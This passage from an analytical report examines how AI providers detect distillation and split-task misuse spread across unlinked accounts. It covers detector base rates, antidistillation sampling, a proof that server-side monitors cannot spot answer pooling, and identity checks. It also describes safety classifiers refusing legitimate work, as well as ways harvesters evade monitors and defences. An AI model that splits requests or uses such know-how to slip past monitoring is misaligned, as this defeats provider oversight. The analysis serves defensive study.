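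Axelsson's real subject was software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In the paper's example, a small network writes a million log records a day, and two break-ins leave ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to a break-in. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Even with perfect recall, only about 2 percent of alarms would be right at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. At 0.001 percent, two-thirds would be right. Recall matters much less. If recall fell from 100 to 70 percent at the lower false positive rate, 58 percent of alarms would still be right.

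The same arithmetic applies to a provider. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations belong to prohibited composite systems (all figures here are invented). A detector with 80 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so 0.8 percent of its alarms are right. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and 7.4 percent of its alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.008 percent.

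Axelsson worried about the people who have to respond to alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. A provider can avoid the problem of bored human reviewers by having a language model review the alarms, but the model may make the same mistakes as the detector.

The base rate also depends on what the provider counts. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). At the midpoint of that range, if a detector caught 80 percent of such spending and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, about 84 percent of the spending it flagged would come from rule-breakers. But the estimate probably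 covers many kinds of violation, and a few heavy users can account for a lot of revenue, so the share of conversations that involve recombination or steering could be far smaller.

A provider can raise the base rate by looking where abuse is concentrated, which is why Anthropic began its check on conversation histories with new accounts. If one new account in 100 were harvesting answers, the alarms from a detector with 80 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate would be right 45 percent of the time. But honest newcomers would get most of the false alarms.

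### Two checks that make the same mistake

The obvious remedy is a second check. Suppose it examines the alarms from the better detector and keeps 90 percent of the true ones but only 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves 72 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so 88 percent are right. In terms of odds, each check multiplies the odds of guilt by its recall divided by its false positive rate:

(1 / 9,999) × (0.8 / 0.001) × (0.9 / 0.01) ≈ 7.2

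This works only if the second check is as accurate on the flagged conversations as on others, and flagged conversations are unusual by definition. If 600 of the 1,000 false alarms come from businesses whose traffic closely resembles harvesting, and the second check flags 90 percent of those again, 544 false alarms remain instead of 10, and only 12 percent of the remaining alarms are right.

Several kinds of legitimate use could cause false alarms. A data-labelling firm may send thousands of similar questions, cover a subject systematically, ask the model to grade answers and give reasons, and divide the work among several API keys. A test of the query distribution, a timing test and a language model that reads the prompts could all flag the firm, because each detects signs that a program is collecting answers in bulk. A research group that compares how models reason looks much the same. Many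 agent frameworks also resemble distillers, because they rewrite earlier turns.

Resellers cause a different problem, because one account can carry both distillation requests and requests from unrelated customers. An alarm about such an account can be right about some conversations and wrong about others, and more checks on the account as a whole won't separate the two.

False alarms also repeat, because the labelling firm's traffic will look the same tomorrow. A thousand false alarms could affect 1,000 customers once each or ten customers 100 times each. The average false positive rate would be the same in both cases, but the second would probably drive those ten customers away.

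### When innocent work is blocked

*Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, sorts refusals by the company's classifiers into five named categories. For four of them (cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing models, and other harms), it includes a warning that harmless or beneficial work can also trigger a refusal. For the fifth, "reasoning_extraction", it lists common causes of refusals, such as a scratchpad that the model fills in before answering, or a field for its reasoning in JSON output.

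A developer might include either one just to get better answers or find mistakes. The classifier would then be right that the prompt asks for the model's reasoning, but the developer wouldn't be distilling anything. A false positive rate that counts only misread prompts leaves out these cases.

Anthropic also warns, in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, that its filters meant to stop work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may occasionally block legitimate requests. An independent user's page, *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), collects complaints from people whose work the company's coding agent refused to continue while they were installing firmware on devices, running routine audit commands or securing their own software. Sometimes one block made every later message in the session fail, probably because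 the program kept resending the text that had triggered it.

These complaints are weak evidence because outsiders can't easily check what the users were doing. They also concern classifiers for dangerous content, not detectors of composite use. But they show how a single error can make someone lose a whole session of work.

Anthropic advises customers who get a reasoning-extraction refusal to change the prompt and, if that also fails, to contact support with the request ID. The customer at least knows that the request was refused and under which category. A provider could count the bans it reverses on appeal, but that would give only a minimum for the number of wrongful bans, because some customers will switch to a competitor without appealing.

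### How sure a provider needs to be

How much confidence a provider needs depends on what it plans to do. If acting on a true alarm prevents harm *B*, and acting on a false one causes harm *H*, acting is worthwhile when the chance *p* that the alarm is right satisfies

p > H / (H + B)

If wrongly banning a business does as much harm as rightly banning one prevents, the provider needs to be more than 50 percent confident that an alarm is right before it bans the account. If a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm, the provider needs more than 95 percent confidence. In that case, an alarm with a 7.4 percent chance of being right would justify little more than watching the account, while one with an 88 percent chance might justify a refusal but not a ban.

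The threshold also depends on the danger. Help with a biological weapon could do enormous harm, so refusing may be reasonable even when most of the people refused are honest biologists. A single answer is worth very little to a distiller, so refusing an innocent customer's request is harder to justify. The table's ratings for suspected distillation are judgements based on this reasoning.

| Response | Case for it | Harm to an innocent customer | Confidence needed |
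|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | Gathers evidence without interrupting anyone | Less privacy, especially if staff read conversations | Low |
| Ask the customer to explain | Honest businesses can often describe their product | Delay and paperwork | Low |
| Slow the account down | Harvesting needs volume | Large evaluations and batch jobs take longer | Medium |
| Refuse the request | Stops that answer and tells the customer why | A failed task, sometimes with a charge | Medium to high |
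| Ban the account | Stops everything it sends | The customer's own product may stop working | High |
| Quietly alter the answers | Spoils the harvested data without alerting the harvester | Worse answers at full price, without warning | Very high |

Providers can restrict accounts gradually. According to 许, Anthropic imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. A developer who triggers the classifier once by accident is therefore less affected than someone who tries thousands of times. However, a badly worded template in an automated program could also trigger it thousands of times.

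Customers can also turn on Anthropic's fallback feature, which lets the API send a declined request to another model, often a less capable one. For about an hour afterwards, requests in that conversation can go straight to the fallback model. A customer flagged by mistake may get a weaker answer, but the response names the model that wrote it, so the customer can decide whether to use it. Reasoning-extraction refusals have no recommended fallback, so those customers have to change the prompt.

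### Paying for blocked requests

On September 24, 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked before the model writes anything. The charges apply to requests blocked under the categories for reasoning extraction, biological harm and competing models, but not to those blocked for cyber harm or other harms. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

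The economic case for charging for refusals is strongest when nearly every attempt fails. A 1,000-token prompt costs 0.8 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's input price. If the safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts, a harvester would pay about 79 cents for failed attempts per success, or about $79,000 for 100,000 successes. If refusals were free, only time and usage limits would restrict how often the harvester could try.

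An honest customer who occasionally triggers a refusal pays almost nothing, but refusals in long conversations are expensive. If an agent resends 200,000 tokens of history, a single refusal would cost $1.60 at the same rate, before any discount for repeated text. That is 200 times the charge for the short prompt. 许 reports that Anthropic admits the charges have a real effect on legitimate users who run into the safeguards.

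Most charges for blocked requests could still fall on innocent customers even with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, which is 许's condition for charging. With 80 percent recall and a rate of exactly 0.1 percent, half of the blocked requests would be innocent if one request in 800 were a real attempt, and more than half if attempts were rarer. Charging for wrongly blocked requests also gives a provider slightly less reason to fix the errors.

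Google may have made a similar change. In the developer forum thread *Issue*, a user reports that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts without using any tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro writes out a refusal that Google charges for. The user also complains that the response doesn't indicate that a safety filter was involved. Anthropic's refusals do indicate this, so its customers know which charges to question.

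### Altering answers without telling the customer

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to reduce what distillers gain from their campaigns. This is one of three actions the agencies want companies to take immediately.

A harvester who gets a refusal or a ban knows that the provider has noticed and can try another account. If the provider alters the answers instead, the harvester may keep paying for data that makes the new model worse. The provider also gains time to find related accounts.

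The harm to a wrongly suspected customer is hard to repair for the same reason. A company might put a subtly wrong answer into its accounts, or spend days looking for a bug that the provider had introduced. It would still pay the normal price and would have no decision to appeal. The provider would also lose a way to discover its own errors, since customers complain about refusals but may blame a bad answer on the model's ordinary mistakes.

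Secret countermeasures may also be harder for honest customers to detect than for harvesters. According to the same advisory, the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for evaluating answers and detecting countermeasures. A small business that uses a model to answer its email is unlikely to have anything similar.

### Making answers bad for training

Researchers have been looking for ways to alter a model's answers so that they harm any model trained on them but remain useful to people. The best-known method, proposed in *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), uses a small proxy model in place of the harvester's student model, which the provider can't see.

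The method can be understood as comparing two copies of the proxy. The provider calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would make it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics, and applies that change to one copy. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the unchanged copy does, training on that token should push a student towards the damaged copy. The method therefore makes the served model choose such tokens more often.

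In symbols, θ is the proxy's weights, *g* is the direction in which its error on the task rises fastest, and ε is a small number. The score for a possible next token *x* is

Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

The server adds λΔ(x) to the served model's log probability for *x* (divided by the temperature) and samples as usual. A larger λ damages the student more and also changes the answers more. The arithmetic is almost the same as in proxy tuning, where a customer steers a large model using the difference between two small ones, except that here the provider does the steering.

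Suppose the served model gives one token 60 percent and another 40 percent at temperature 1, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying the probabilities by e^−0.5 and e^0.5 respectively and rescaling gives 36 percent and 64 percent. The second token is now the more likely one, even though both were reasonable choices.

The provider calculates *g* only once, but has to run both copies of the proxy for every token. In the original experiments, the served model had 7 billion weights and each copy of the proxy had 3 billion, so if computation is proportional to the number of weights, the method nearly doubled it. The percentage increase would be much smaller for a large commercial model with the same small proxy.

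Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which also makes answers worse for training. Raising the temperature made the student worse than it had been before distillation only when it reduced the served model's accuracy to 20 percent. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the served model still got 70 percent right. The student came from a different model family than the proxy, so the provider doesn't have to guess exactly which model the harvester is training.

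Accuracy alone makes the results look better than they are. At a setting with 82.0 percent accuracy, a sample answer about saving for a wallet is mostly normal but calls the saver "Stingy Betty" for no reason. At 70.8 percent, an answer about selling paintings begins by repeating the word "fiber" and claiming that the model handles only a certain kind of computer request, then solves the problem correctly. At 28.4 percent, much of the sample's reasoning is an unreadable mix of English and Chinese, but the final answer is still right.

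*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) measured this loss by having a language model rate how natural the reasoning was. Antidistillation sampling lowered the ratings by 27.2 to 46.8 percent, depending on the dataset. The paper's own method, which edits the reasoning after the model has found its answer, lowered them by at most 6.2 percent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that a defence has to preserve fluent reasoning as well as correct final answers.

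Other successors change less of the text or choose the changes more carefully. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* found that replacing 30 tokens had little effect, but rewriting the reasoning more thoroughly reduced student models' accuracy on a general-knowledge test to about 10 percent, close to guessing. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of the reasoning and explicitly aims to make the changes hard to detect. That would help against a harvester who inspects the data, but it would also make a wrongly suspected customer even less likely to notice the changes.

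How long the damage lasts is less certain. *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that a student whose training adapted to antidistillation sampling scored 11.92 percentage points higher than one trained the ordinary way. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tested students whose training continued after distillation, as it usually does when companies develop a model. It used three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which reduced the served model's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. All three initially harmed the student. After reinforcement learning, students from the two weaker settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and it made the served model nearly useless.

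These experiments used very small models, with 0.5 billion weights for the student and 1.5 billion for the served model, so the results may not carry over to commercial ones. But even the weakest setting would give innocent customers more wrong answers. Suppose a provider applied it to the 1,000 conversations that the better detector wrongly flagged, each with one question, and that the unaltered model would have answered 800 correctly. A 10 percent loss would make about 80 of those answers wrong, or about one for each harvesting conversation the detector caught.

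Most of this research also assumes that customers can read the model's full reasoning, but GPT, Claude and Gemini models return only summaries, as Javaheri and colleagues note. A provider that already hides the reasoning would have to alter either the summary or the answer that honest customers are paying for.

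## What can no detector learn from server-side signals alone?

A provider can reduce the detection mistakes that come from weak classifiers, short logs or badly set thresholds. Other mistakes would remain even with perfect classifiers and unlimited logs, because the server never receives the fact that separates a harmful use from an innocent one. In their study of unlinkable accounts, Sun and colleagues prove that such mistakes occur when customers pool answers elsewhere, and calculate how many innocent requests a provider would have to refuse to compensate for them.

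### Two worlds with the same logs

The proof starts from the case of requests A, B and C described at the beginning. Three groups that the provider can't link each ask for a different function. Anyone with all three can build a program that the provider forbids, but one or two aren't enough. The provider's logs are the same whether one person is behind all three groups and joins the answers (the pooled world) or three strangers each use the function they asked for (the separate world).

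If the same monitor runs in both worlds and uses the same random numbers for any random choices, it makes the same decision on the first request, because that request is identical in both. When the second request arrives, the monitor's history is also identical, so it makes the same decision again, and this continues to the end of the log. If it allows all three requests, the forbidden program can exist in the pooled world but not in the separate one. If it refuses one, it prevents harm in the pooled world but refuses an innocent user in the separate one. A monitor that refuses everything prevents the harm, but it still can't distinguish the two worlds.

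Looking inside the model doesn't help a provider tell the two worlds apart. The provider can read the model's answers, record its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request), draw extra samples, or train a classifier on all of these. But the model computes its answers and activations from the requests and some random numbers, which are the same in both worlds, and what the customers do later isn't an input. By the data processing inequality, processing a record can make its information easier to use but can't add information. The proof covers any signal the provider computes from its logs, as long as the calculation has no separate source of information about who pools the answers.

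The same reasoning applies to a customer who sends a long list of test questions and may either score the answers or train a model on them.

Combining several checks doesn't help either, because the logs are the same with or without pooling, so each check is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. A provider that put the chance of pooling at one in 10,000 before running its checks should still put it at one in 10,000 afterwards.

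This holds only if the logs are the same. If someone pays for all three accounts with one card, or pastes the joined program into a later request, the logs differ and a monitor can use the difference. A provider may also know from past cases that similar requests from new accounts within the same hour often belong together, and a monitor can use such correlations without contradicting the proof. A filter can make an answer less useful for the forbidden program by leaving out a detail, but it would leave out the same detail for the three strangers.

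### The cost of blocking without knowing

A monitor that can't distinguish the two worlds can still stop the forbidden program, but only by refusing requests in both. Sun and colleagues calculate this trade-off for an ideal monitor with the provider's full history, exact information about what each request supplies, and unlimited computing power. No real monitor with the same logs can do better, because the ideal one could always make the same decisions without using its extra information.

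Suppose a forbidden task has two pieces, and the person attempting it requests both. Three innocent customers also request the first piece, and ten request the second. The monitor receives four requests for the first piece and can't tell which is the dangerous one, so to be sure of stopping the task there, it has to refuse all four, including the three innocent ones. Stopping the task at the second piece would mean refusing ten innocent requests, so three is the fewest it can refuse and still be sure of stopping the task. If the monitor instead refuses all four requests with probability one half, it stops the task half the time and refuses 1.5 innocent requests on average.

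The general formula comes from the same reasoning. Suppose a piece has *c* matched benign requests. If the monitor refuses the dangerous request with probability *r*, it refuses each matched request with the same probability, or *cr* of them on average. Let *d* be the smallest value of *c* among a task's pieces. To bring the task's success rate down to *s*, the monitor has to stop it with probability 1 − *s*, which costs at least *d*(1 − *s*) innocent requests. Adding up the tasks gives *B* ≥ *D*(1 − *s*), so the lowest success rate that a monitor can achieve is

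s = max(0, 1 − B/D)

The terms are:

- *s*, the success rate of the task that succeeds most often;
- *B*, the number of matched benign requests that the monitor refuses on average;
- *D*, the sum of the tasks' values of *d*, which is the smallest number of matched benign requests it has to refuse to stop every task.

To reach this minimum, the monitor should use one coin toss for all tasks. Suppose someone attempts two tasks and would be satisfied with either. With a separate toss for each, at least one task succeeds 75 percent of the time. With a single toss, both tasks succeed or fail together, so that chance falls to 50 percent.

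The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The person makes one attempt at each piece.
- The listed pieces are the only way to complete a task.
- Each matched request belongs to only one piece of one task.
- Given everything the monitor can see, each request for a piece is equally likely to be the dangerous one.
- The monitor knows which piece of each task has the fewest innocent requests.

The most important assumption is that every request for a piece looks equally suspicious, because this rules out clues in the wording or the customer's history.

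The dataset has 91 tasks with 365 pieces in all. If each piece has one matched benign request, *d* is 1 for every task and *D* is 91. Halving the success rate then means refusing 45.5 of the 365 matched requests on average, or 12.5 percent. Stopping every task means refusing 91, or 24.9 percent, because a task has about four pieces on average and the monitor has to block one of them. If the provider refuses at most 1 percent of matched requests, *B* is 3.65 and the success rate is still 96 percent.

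In the full data, each piece has between 10 and 53 matched requests, for a total of 11,393. The monitor can stop each task by blocking the piece with the fewest matched requests. This makes *D* 1,998 and lowers the share of matched requests it must block to stop every task to 17.5 percent. A provider willing to stop only some tasks could start with those that require blocking the fewest requests. Stopping a quarter of the tasks this way blocks 2.2 percent of matched requests.

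### When innocent customers are recognisable

The monitor can do much better than the formula when a customer's history makes one request more suspicious than another. Suppose all innocent requests for a particular function come from one software company with an established account, and the person attempting the forbidden task is a newcomer. The monitor can choose one piece of each task and refuse the first request for it from any group it hasn't seen before. The company has one request refused and is then a known customer. Over 91 tasks, the monitor refuses 91 of the 11,393 matched requests, or 0.8 percent, and stops every task.

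At the other extreme, every innocent project also comes from a group that looks new. The monitor then refuses every request for the chosen pieces, and the loss to innocent projects returns to 17.5 percent. The requested functions are the same in both cases, but the loss is about 22 times as high when the provider can't recognise returning customers.

A provider can also apply the rule only some of the time, with probability λ. The success rate is then 1 − λ, and the share of matched requests lost is λ times the share lost when the rule always applies. Halving the success rate would therefore mean losing 0.4 percent of matched requests if innocent customers were recognisable and 8.8 percent if they all looked new.

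Real traffic probably lies between these extremes. When Sun and colleagues assigned innocent requests to groups at random in 800 different ways and allowed 1 percent of matched requests to be refused, the median success rate was 80 percent. The middle 90 percent of results ranged from 36 to 91 percent. A provider could measure how its own customers are grouped, but public data doesn't show this. Repeated attempts generally reduce the advantage that recognisable groups give the monitor.

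### How the monitors performed

To test real monitors, the researchers needed forbidden tasks that someone could complete only by combining separate answers. They started with 500 synthetic programming tasks, ran the code only in an isolated environment, and used nine of the tasks to develop their procedure. Of the remaining 491, they kept 262 that met three conditions: two commercial models refused the whole task, a smaller local model couldn't complete it alone, and separately requested pieces worked when joined. They then narrowed these to the 91 tasks that had at least ten matched benign requests for every piece. A matched request counted only if the model's answer to it passed the same automatic tests as the original piece.

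The researchers also changed which of the matching requests supplied the answer for the forbidden task, but kept the text and order of the traffic the same. A monitor therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising the style of the original requests.

The table shows results for 21 tasks that the researchers set aside for the final test, with one attempt at each piece. A monitor was within the limits if it refused at most 1 percent of matched requests and at most 0.5 percent of unrelated ones.

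| Monitor | Tasks that succeeded | Matched requests refused | Unrelated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary (best practical monitor within the limits) | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Matching against known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of what every request supplies | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |
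| Knowledge of who pools the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows show the value of knowing who pools the answers. A monitor given exactly what every request supplies can stop all the tasks, but only by refusing more than a fifth of the matched requests. A monitor also told who pools the answers can wait until someone is about to receive the last missing piece and refuse only that request. Its perfect score follows from its definition, so it isn't evidence that anyone could build such a monitor, but it does show that a provider with this one additional fact wouldn't need to refuse any innocent requests.

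Part of the 22.3 percent loss comes from having to decide immediately. On the same data, someone who could review the finished log and choose the least disruptive refusals would need to refuse about 17 percent of requests.

The researchers also divided the rate at which each monitor refused dangerous requests by the rate at which it refused matched benign ones. A refusal should multiply the odds that a request is dangerous rather than a matched benign one by this ratio. The ratio was 1.015 for the best practical monitor within the limits. In a separate test on 11 families of tasks that the monitors hadn't seen, the median was 1.03 across 1,381 threshold settings. The judge with a running summary had a median of 1.6 in that test, but it was never within the limits. Even a ratio of 1.6 would raise odds of one in 10,000 to only 1.6 in 10,000.

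Five of eight scoring methods distinguished ordinary traffic from requests for pieces needed to build a forbidden program, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. Their scores did not show whether the customer making a request was building such a program.

### How far the results apply

The practical monitors were weaker than those a large provider could run. Four of them used a judge with only 2 billion weights and read only the first 400 characters of the current request. All the matched requests began with the same 162-character introduction, followed by background, so in 2,488 of the 2,491 matched requests in the final test, the question came after the text the judges read. The 97.6 percent figure is therefore poor evidence about the best monitor a provider could build today. The monitor with exact knowledge is more informative, because it interprets every request without error and still has to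 refuse 22.3 percent of the matched ones.

The researchers also selected the programming tasks because splitting them works. Nearly half of the 491 candidates failed at least one of their conditions, and every task in the final set had plenty of innocent demand for each of its pieces. That may be realistic for ordinary software, since many people want to compress files, but some dangerous projects need a piece that almost nobody else requests. In the formula, *d* is then close to zero, and the provider can stop the task with almost no loss to innocent users. Refusing one piece can also stop several tasks if they share it. When 80 percent of the pieces were shared, the loss from stopping every task fell from 17.5 to 13.4 percent.

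The matched benign requests were synthetic too, and a single model produced most of them by rewriting the originals. Their number doesn't affect the percentages, because multiplying the demand for every piece by ten also multiplies *D* by ten. But the percentages do depend on how demand varies between pieces, which nobody has measured in a provider's real traffic.

A provider might also care more about the share of all its customers' requests that it refuses. If a share π of innocent requests are matched ones, the overall refusal rate is

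π × (refusal rate for matched requests) + (1 − π) × (refusal rate for unrelated requests)

In one simulation, π was 0.061 percent. A monitor with exact knowledge could stop every forbidden task by refusing 25.5 percent of the matched requests, or about 155 in every million innocent requests. In another simulation, π was 5 percent and the same policy refused about 12,700 per million. Sun and colleagues warn that averaging over all traffic can make a policy seem less disruptive than it is. They are right that the average doesn't show which users are refused most, because a company that makes backup software might lose a quarter of its requests. But if the forbidden task could kill many people, refusing 155 requests per million might well be worthwhile. The harder problem would be building the monitor, which needs a complete list of forbidden tasks and must recognise every request that supplies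 a piece of one.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which dangerous requests look exactly like innocent ones. The operators in Anthropic's February report shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests, and the prompts OpenAI found in July had an unusual purpose in common. A provider can detect campaigns like these because their logs differ from those of unrelated customers. The proof shows that a provider can't guarantee that it will catch every campaign without also refusing innocent requests, but it doesn't predict how many campaigns a provider will miss.

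### Why other studies found that monitors work

Several studies described earlier found that monitors with a longer memory catch many more split tasks. These findings are compatible with the proof, because each study gave the monitor some way to group the pieces or included few innocent requests for the same help.

In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, all the pieces of a task are in one conversation. The provider knows that they belong together and that the same customer receives all the answers, so the only difficulty is recognising the task that the pieces form.

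The cross-account monitor by Brown and colleagues has to find the groups itself by looking for suspicious conversations that resemble one another. The researchers say this works when the pieces of a task leave enough repeated, related evidence and innocent traffic doesn't overwhelm it. Few of their innocent conversations would have resembled the hacking tasks, so the monitor could refuse whole groups of similar requests without determining whether anyone was pooling the answers, and still turn away few innocent customers.

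TwinGate, the earlier system by Sun and colleagues, also relies on resemblance. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants to commit arson asks separate questions about overloaded circuits, outdated wiring and electrical cords. An encoder can learn that these questions are related. Few ordinary requests resemble them, but an electrician or an insurance investigator might ask all three.

When the later study added such innocent customers, an adapted TwinGate had no useful setting. Thresholds that kept refusals of matched requests within 1 percent blocked 43 to 63 percent of ordinary traffic, so the version chosen for the test blocked nothing. The problem was partly technical, because the adapted version read only the first 64 tokens of each request, usually less than 5 percent of the text. After Sun and colleagues fixed this, it separated needed pieces from ordinary traffic moderately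 well, with an AUC of 0.78, but still blocked nothing within the limits. TwinGate was trained on data from general safety benchmarks, which may also have prepared it poorly for long programming requests.

Studies that use unrelated innocent traffic therefore measure how well a monitor detects unusual activity, while those that use matched requests measure whether it can identify the customer who will misuse ordinary help.

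### Information in permitted answers

So far, each answer has either supplied a whole piece or nothing. Real answers can also help a little, by making someone more confident about a fact they half knew. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this kind of help. If someone gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of *p* before talking to the model and *q* afterwards, the leakage is

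q × log(q / p)

When someone's confidence rises from 10 to 90 percent, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the person still has almost no idea of the answer. Leakage depends on what the person already knew, which the provider also can't see, so the same answer may tell an expert nothing but give a beginner the missing fact.

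The experiment used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. The same filter checked the larger model's inputs and answers. A smaller model asked the larger one related but more innocent questions and combined what it learned. With Mistral 7B as the smaller model, average leakage on biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 when it tried to trick the larger model into answering the forbidden question directly. The filter also raised fewer flags, 0.34 per attempt instead of 1.15. The difference in leakage was statistically significant in three of four comparisons, but not for Mistral on chemistry. These are small models from 2024, so the effect sizes probably don't carry over to current systems.

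A provider could try to limit the total leakage. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, Glukhov and colleagues prove that *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for dependence between the answers that is zero in the simplest case. One way to enforce the limit is to return the model's real answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. The chance of a real answer is then

t = min(ε / (the most that one answer could leak), 1)

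Suppose one answer could leak 1 unit, and the provider wants ten answers to leak no more than 0.5 in total. Each may then leak 0.05, so if the provider limits leakage by returning blanks at random, it can give a real answer only one time in 20. Honest customers who ask about the same subject get blanks just as often, which makes the model only 5 percent as useful to them. Other methods may do better, but the researchers also prove a more general limit. A method that restricts leakage can still be useful to people who want different knowledge, but it is much less useful to people who have a good reason to want something close to the forbidden knowledge.

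Glukhov and colleagues compare this problem with the history of data privacy. Organisations used to publish records about people after removing the names, until researchers showed that they could identify individuals by combining the remaining details with other sources. Differential privacy, a mathematical framework from 2006, adds random noise to limit how much published results can reveal about any one person. Glukhov and colleagues want AI safety to make a similar change, from checking whether each answer is acceptable to limiting what someone can infer from many answers.

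To set such a limit, a provider has to know *k*, the number of answers one person can combine. It can count the answers it sent to a single account or a linked group. But if three unlinked groups pool ten answers each, *k* is 30, and a limit designed for ten allows three times the intended leakage. To be safe against any pooling, the provider would have to treat all its customers as one person. With a million relevant answers and the same total limit of 0.5, it could return a real answer to only one in two million requests.

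## What further evidence could a provider obtain, and at what price?

A provider could set much better limits if it knew how many people were behind its accounts, or what they did with the answers. The request log shows neither, so the provider would have to get that evidence from identity checks, other companies' records, or running the customer's software on its own servers. All of these have drawbacks, and some common business arrangements leave a provider with even less evidence than an ordinary log gives it.

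### Why counting by account fails

Providers usually set limits per account, such as an amount of free credit or a number of requests per day. Someone who opens 100 accounts gets 100 times the limit. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, a term from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper on whether a system can tell its users apart when no central authority vouches for them.

A provider could give each account a task that uses up some resource, such as a puzzle that keeps an ordinary laptop busy for a minute. If two accounts solve their puzzles in the same minute, there are probably two laptops behind them. Douceur proved that this approach has two weaknesses. Someone with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest user can pass as ρ users, so a company with 1,000 machines can pass as 1,000 people. And unless every account gets its puzzle at the same time, one laptop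 can solve the puzzles for any number of accounts, one after another.

Letting established users vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a new account needs *q* existing users to vouch for it, anyone who controls *q* accounts can admit as many more as they like.

Douceur concluded that a large system needs a trusted authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that the authority has to find and revoke stolen certificates, and that someone has to check, usually by hand or in person, that nobody gets two.

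Cheap identities also weaken the monitors described in the previous section. When Sun and colleagues allowed sixteen attempts at each piece of a forbidden task instead of one, the median success rate in their tests with randomly grouped customers rose from 80 to 99 percent. They conclude that effective protection requires either reliably linking accounts or imposing a real cost on new identities and repeated attempts.

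### Payments, deposits and limits

Payment data is the easiest evidence of identity to obtain, because providers already collect it. It helped connect the accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. It is much less useful for identifying a reseller's customers. The grey-market services that Okta investigated accept cryptocurrency from their customers and buy the access themselves, so the provider sees only how the reseller paid.

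A provider could also ask new customers for a deposit. This has an advantage over Douceur's puzzles, because an attacker can reuse a laptop once it has solved a puzzle but can't use the same $50 to back two accounts while the provider holds it. At $50 each, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February report would have tied up $1.2 million. A large AI company could probably afford that, while some students couldn't afford $50. Douceur's ρ applies here too, since a deposit high enough to deter the richest attacker would shut out many honest customers. Deposits also do little to deter someone who pays with stolen cards.

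Request limits on new accounts slow harvesting only if something else keeps the number of accounts low. The February campaigns collected about 16 million exchanges. With a limit of 100 requests per account per day, 24,000 accounts could have collected that many in a week, but 240 accounts would have needed almost two years. Among honest customers, such limits most hurt a start-up whose product attracts thousands of users on its first day.

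### Checking documents

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users to prove who they are. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also have to give their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI introduced a similar check for organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which would allow one person to verify four or five a year.

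These checks make a large network of accounts much harder to build, because the operator needs a document and often a face for each account. They cost the provider little. Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem* lists a price of $0.33 to check a person and $2 or more to check a business, so checking 24,000 people would cost about $8,000. Didit, which sells these checks, concedes that they can't detect distillation. It recommends them only for riskier access, such as accounts with large quotas, so that most developers can skip them.

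Identity checks burden customers more than providers. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs or student cards, and OpenAI required an ID from a country where it offers its API. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic says its partner Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal.

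Okta recommends that providers require passkeys, login credentials that are tied to a device and hard to create in bulk. Okta's own software supports them. It hasn't seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks, but this is weak evidence that they prevent fraud, since fraudsters have little reason to deal with passkeys while they can find services that don't require them. Okta also recommends replacing permanent API keys with short-lived credentials, since a key that works indefinitely is easy to resell.

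Even a perfect identity check wouldn't show who pools answers. Two colleagues can each open an account with their own passport and combine the answers they get. The check would confirm that they are two different people, which could make their accounts look less connected.

### Proving that a customer is new without giving a name

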